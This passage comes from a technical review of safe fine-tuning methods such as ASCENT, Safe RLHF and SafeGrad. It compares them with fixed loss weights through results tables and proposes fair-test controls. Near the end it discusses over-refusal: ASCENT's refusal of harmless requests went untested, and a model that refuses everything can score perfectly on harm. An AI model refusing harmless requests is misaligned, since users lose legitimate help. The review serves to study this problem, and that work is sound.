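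The refresh interval also matters in *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a safe fine-tuning method that alternates ordinary task training with occasional safety steps. For each safety step, ASCENT estimates how changing the weights would affect a guard model's rating of the answers to 50 harmful prompts. It keeps the 32 strongest components of this gradient in each weight matrix and moves the weights a fixed distance along them. Between safety steps, it shrinks the parts of the task update that oppose those components.

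The table shows how results changed when Qi and colleagues varied the number of task steps between safety steps. Each cell gives the task score and then the attack success rate, both averaged over four models. The task score measures overlap with reference summaries for SAMSum and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Every 4 steps | Every 8 | Every 16 | Every 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 43.1 / 8.3 | 44.0 / 8.9 | 45.4 / 11.1 | 45.5 / 15.8 |
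| AG News | 92.5 / 3.9 | 93.2 / 4.2 | 94.3 / 5.4 | 94.4 / 9.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.2 / 5.3 | 90.9 / 5.8 | 92.0 / 7.3 | 92.1 / 11.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 89.1 / 4.3 | 89.9 / 4.8 | 90.9 / 6.0 | 91.0 / 10.4 |

Longer intervals improved task scores but reduced safety on all four tasks, so the interval acts as a trade-off weight. Qi and colleagues chose 16 because it was the longest interval at which the safety gradient kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to its earlier value for every model and task. The developer still has to choose the 0.8 threshold, the number of components, the length of the safety step and the strength of the shrinking.

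Other methods have such settings. SafeTulu depends on the share of data removed, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes Safe LoRA as depending on a similarity threshold for projecting an update.

Replacing the trade-off weight can still be useful if the new setting is easier to choose. ASCENT used the same settings for four models and four tasks. Yang and colleagues report that AsFT works well with any penalty strength from 0.1 to 10. If a fine-tuning provider had to retune a fixed weight for every customer but could leave one of these settings unchanged, switching would save a lot of work.

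### Setting a safety level instead of a weight

Safe RLHF makes the developer's choice more explicit. As Li and colleagues describe it, a cost model scores how harmful each response is, and training maximizes helpfulness subject to the cost being no more than zero. The developer specifies this limit, and the algorithm adjusts the weight on safety during training to meet it.

In the one-parameter example, suppose the developer requires a safety loss of at most 0.02. The best allowed value of $\theta$ is then 0.8, the same value a weighted sum with $\rho = 4$ reaches. If the task loss becomes ten times as large, the weighted sum with $\rho = 4$ ends at 0.29, and its safety loss rises to 0.26. With the limit, $\theta$ stays at 0.8 because the weight on safety rises to 40. SafeGrad also stays at the same value, but at $\theta = 1$, where it gives up any task improvement that conflicts with safety.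 A limit lets the developer choose how much of that improvement to accept.

Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model in their experiments was already close to Safe RLHF's limit on harm. If so, the method's small effect on harmlessness was enough to meet that limit, and a developer who wanted a safer model would have needed to set a stricter limit.

A model can also meet a limit on average while some of its responses break it. Li and colleagues write the limit as applying to every response, but only 68% of responses were harmless after training. The average cost was still below zero, which suggests that training enforced the limit only on average.

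The developer still has to decide how much harm is acceptable, as measured by a learned cost model that may be wrong. Li and colleagues also consider Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, because it adjusts the safety weight during training. The SPARD defense applies a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning by correcting a task step when the safety loss exceeds a threshold.

### What changing weights could gain

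Adjusting gradients could still help even when each update can be written as a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients. The weights change from step to step, so a whole run may match no single fixed weight.

One reason to adjust gradients is to adapt to unknown data, since a provider does not know in advance how much harmful material a customer will upload. A fixed weight that works when 5% of the data is harmful may be too small at 25%, as SafeInstr's results suggest. The provider could instead set one large weight for the worst case. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since SafeGrad lost only about one point with $\rho = 100$, though Yi and colleagues did not test that weight without projection.

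Large fixed weights can also make training unstable. In the one-parameter example, a weighted sum with $\rho = 99$ ends at 0.99, but plain gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds 0.02. SafeGrad with $\rho = 1$ approaches 1 at step sizes up to 50 times as large. Adam rescales its steps, so SafeGrad's advantage may be smaller in practice.

Changing the loss weights during training can also save time when there is no trade-off. *MGDA-Decoupled* includes a two-parameter problem in which both losses are lowest at the same point, but one loss has a much steeper slope. Equal fixed weights took 1,201 steps to reach that point, and the paper's own method took 265. Standard MGDA did worse than fixed weights because it never reached the point. It got to a curve on which the steep loss was already at its minimum, put nearly all the weight on that loss's tiny gradient and stalled.

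The strongest theoretical case comes from compromises that no fixed weight can reach. The one-variable version of a standard test problem by Fonseca and Fleming has losses

$$L_{\text{task}} = 1 - e^{-(\theta + 1)^2}, \qquad L_{\text{safe}} = 1 - e^{-(\theta - 1)^2}.$$

At $\theta = 0$, both losses are 0.63, so their sum is 1.26, compared with 0.98 near either end. Equal weights therefore push the model away from the middle, and unequal weights don't make it stop there either. A run that starts at $\theta = 1$ and lowers the task loss while keeping the safety loss at or below 0.63 stops at $\theta = 0$. This supports limiting the safety loss more than it supports projection, which would hold the model near $\theta = 1$.

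Researchers do not know how often compromises of this kind occur in language models. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) criticizes fixed weights in preference training but points out that work on combining gradients has mostly used simple supervised tasks and problems like this one.

### Comparisons with fixed weights

Doubts about these methods predate their use in safety training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the losses, with standard regularization, matched or beat more complex methods in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about weighted sums of the losses with well-chosen weights on language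 and vision tasks. It also warned that earlier studies had compared new methods with poorly tuned baselines.

Experiments with language models and safety data are less conclusive. *MGDA-Decoupled* compared methods using the same DPO losses and data. On Gemma-2-2B, its method beat equal fixed weights on all four objectives, but by only 0.3 to 0.7 points in net win rate (wins minus losses against reference responses). On a smaller Qwen model, the margins were 0.3 to 1.4 points. The paper tested whether each method's improvement over the starting model was significant, but did not test improvements over equal weights. It tried no other fixed weights, and harmlessness was not among the objectives.

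Chen and colleagues varied the fixed weights, so the better trade-offs they report for RACO are stronger evidence than a single comparison would be, even though RACO had an extra constant to tune. However, comparing the methods by number of steps understates RACO's relative computation, because RACO requires a separate gradient for each objective and a weighted sum requires only one.

P-GAPO did not clearly beat fixed weights, since it did slightly worse at both ends of the range. The same weight also means different things in the two methods, so comparing the whole range of results is more informative than comparing runs with matching weights.

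ASCENT's experiments include the most carefully matched controls. Qi and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time while keeping the harmful prompts, the guard model, and the number and length of safety steps the same. The results are averages over four tasks and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B. The row with one safety step comes from a separate ablation.

| Training | Task score | Attack success rate |
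|---|---|---|
| Task only | 80.3 | 32.2 |
| One safety step at the start | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Repeated safety steps | 73.7 | 18.6 |
| Repeated steps along the full safety gradient | 67.6 | 16.7 |
| ASCENT | 81.2 | 7.8 |

Repeated access to safety data does not explain ASCENT's results. But the control without adjusted task updates used settings matched to ASCENT's rather than tuned for the control itself. Repeating the safety steps more than doubled this control's loss in task score and left safety almost unchanged, so a single step was a better setting for it, and a shorter step might have been better still. Even with one safety step, though, the control was 4 points behind ASCENT on the tasks and 11 points behind on safety, so tuning would have to close a large gap.

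ASCENT's adjustment to task updates raised the average task score by 7.5 points over repeated safety steps alone, but the theory behind ASCENT does not account for this gain. Between safety steps, ASCENT multiplies each opposing component of the task update by $1/(1 + \lambda w_i^2)$, where $w_i$ is that component's share of the safety gradient. The squares of these shares add up to 1, and Qi and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, so no component shrinks by more than half. If all 32 components are equally strong, each shrinks by about 3%. To first order, shrinking part of a task update cannot make the model learn the task faster.

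Qi and colleagues also did not test whether ASCENT makes models refuse harmless requests. Their main safety benchmark includes 100 harmless examples, but they left these out. The model's attack success rate fell well below its level before fine-tuning, so over-refusal is a real possibility.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of SafeGrad would switch only the projection on or off and try a wide range of values for $\rho$ in both versions, including very large ones. It would then compare the two sets of trade-offs, because a single pair of runs may just be different points on the same Pareto front.

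The learning rate needs separate tuning for each version. *DataRx* (2026) found that higher learning rates generally improve task accuracy and that the choice of rate also affects how much safety a model loses, so changing the rate is itself a way to trade safety against accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that SafeInstr and another defense based on safety data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Using a single default rate could therefore understate how well a baseline works.

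Another useful control would be to record SafeGrad's changing weight during a run, then train again with the average as a fixed weight. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) did something similar outside safety training, reusing weights from three specialized methods. The fixed weights gave competitive results but could be less stable. If the same happened with SafeGrad, its formula would be useful mainly for finding a good weight.

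Adapting to unknown data is a main argument for changing weights, so the developer should choose all settings at one ratio of harmful data and test them at other ratios without retuning. The tests should include harmless data such as Alpaca.

Safety scores also need to be read alongside what the model can still do. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* makes this argument in its title. A model that refuses everything, or produces nonsense, can get a perfect harmful score. Tests should therefore include the fine-tuning task, general ability, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest. Yi and colleagues measured only task accuracy and harmful answers, so we don't know how either version of SafeGrad's safety loss affects over-refusal.

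The usual objection to tuning fixed weights is that it takes too much compute, and Xin and colleagues say their own grid search took a prohibitive amount. A search here would take much less. Six values of $\rho$, three learning rates and five random seeds make 90 runs. At the 27.7 gigabyte-hours that Yi and colleagues report for a run of SafeGrad, these would take about 2,500 gigabyte-hours, equivalent to using all the memory of one 80-gigabyte processor for 31 hours. Larger models would need more, but developers might be able to tune the weights on small ones first. In the image experiments of *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, the best weights stayed fairly similar as networks became deeper and wider.
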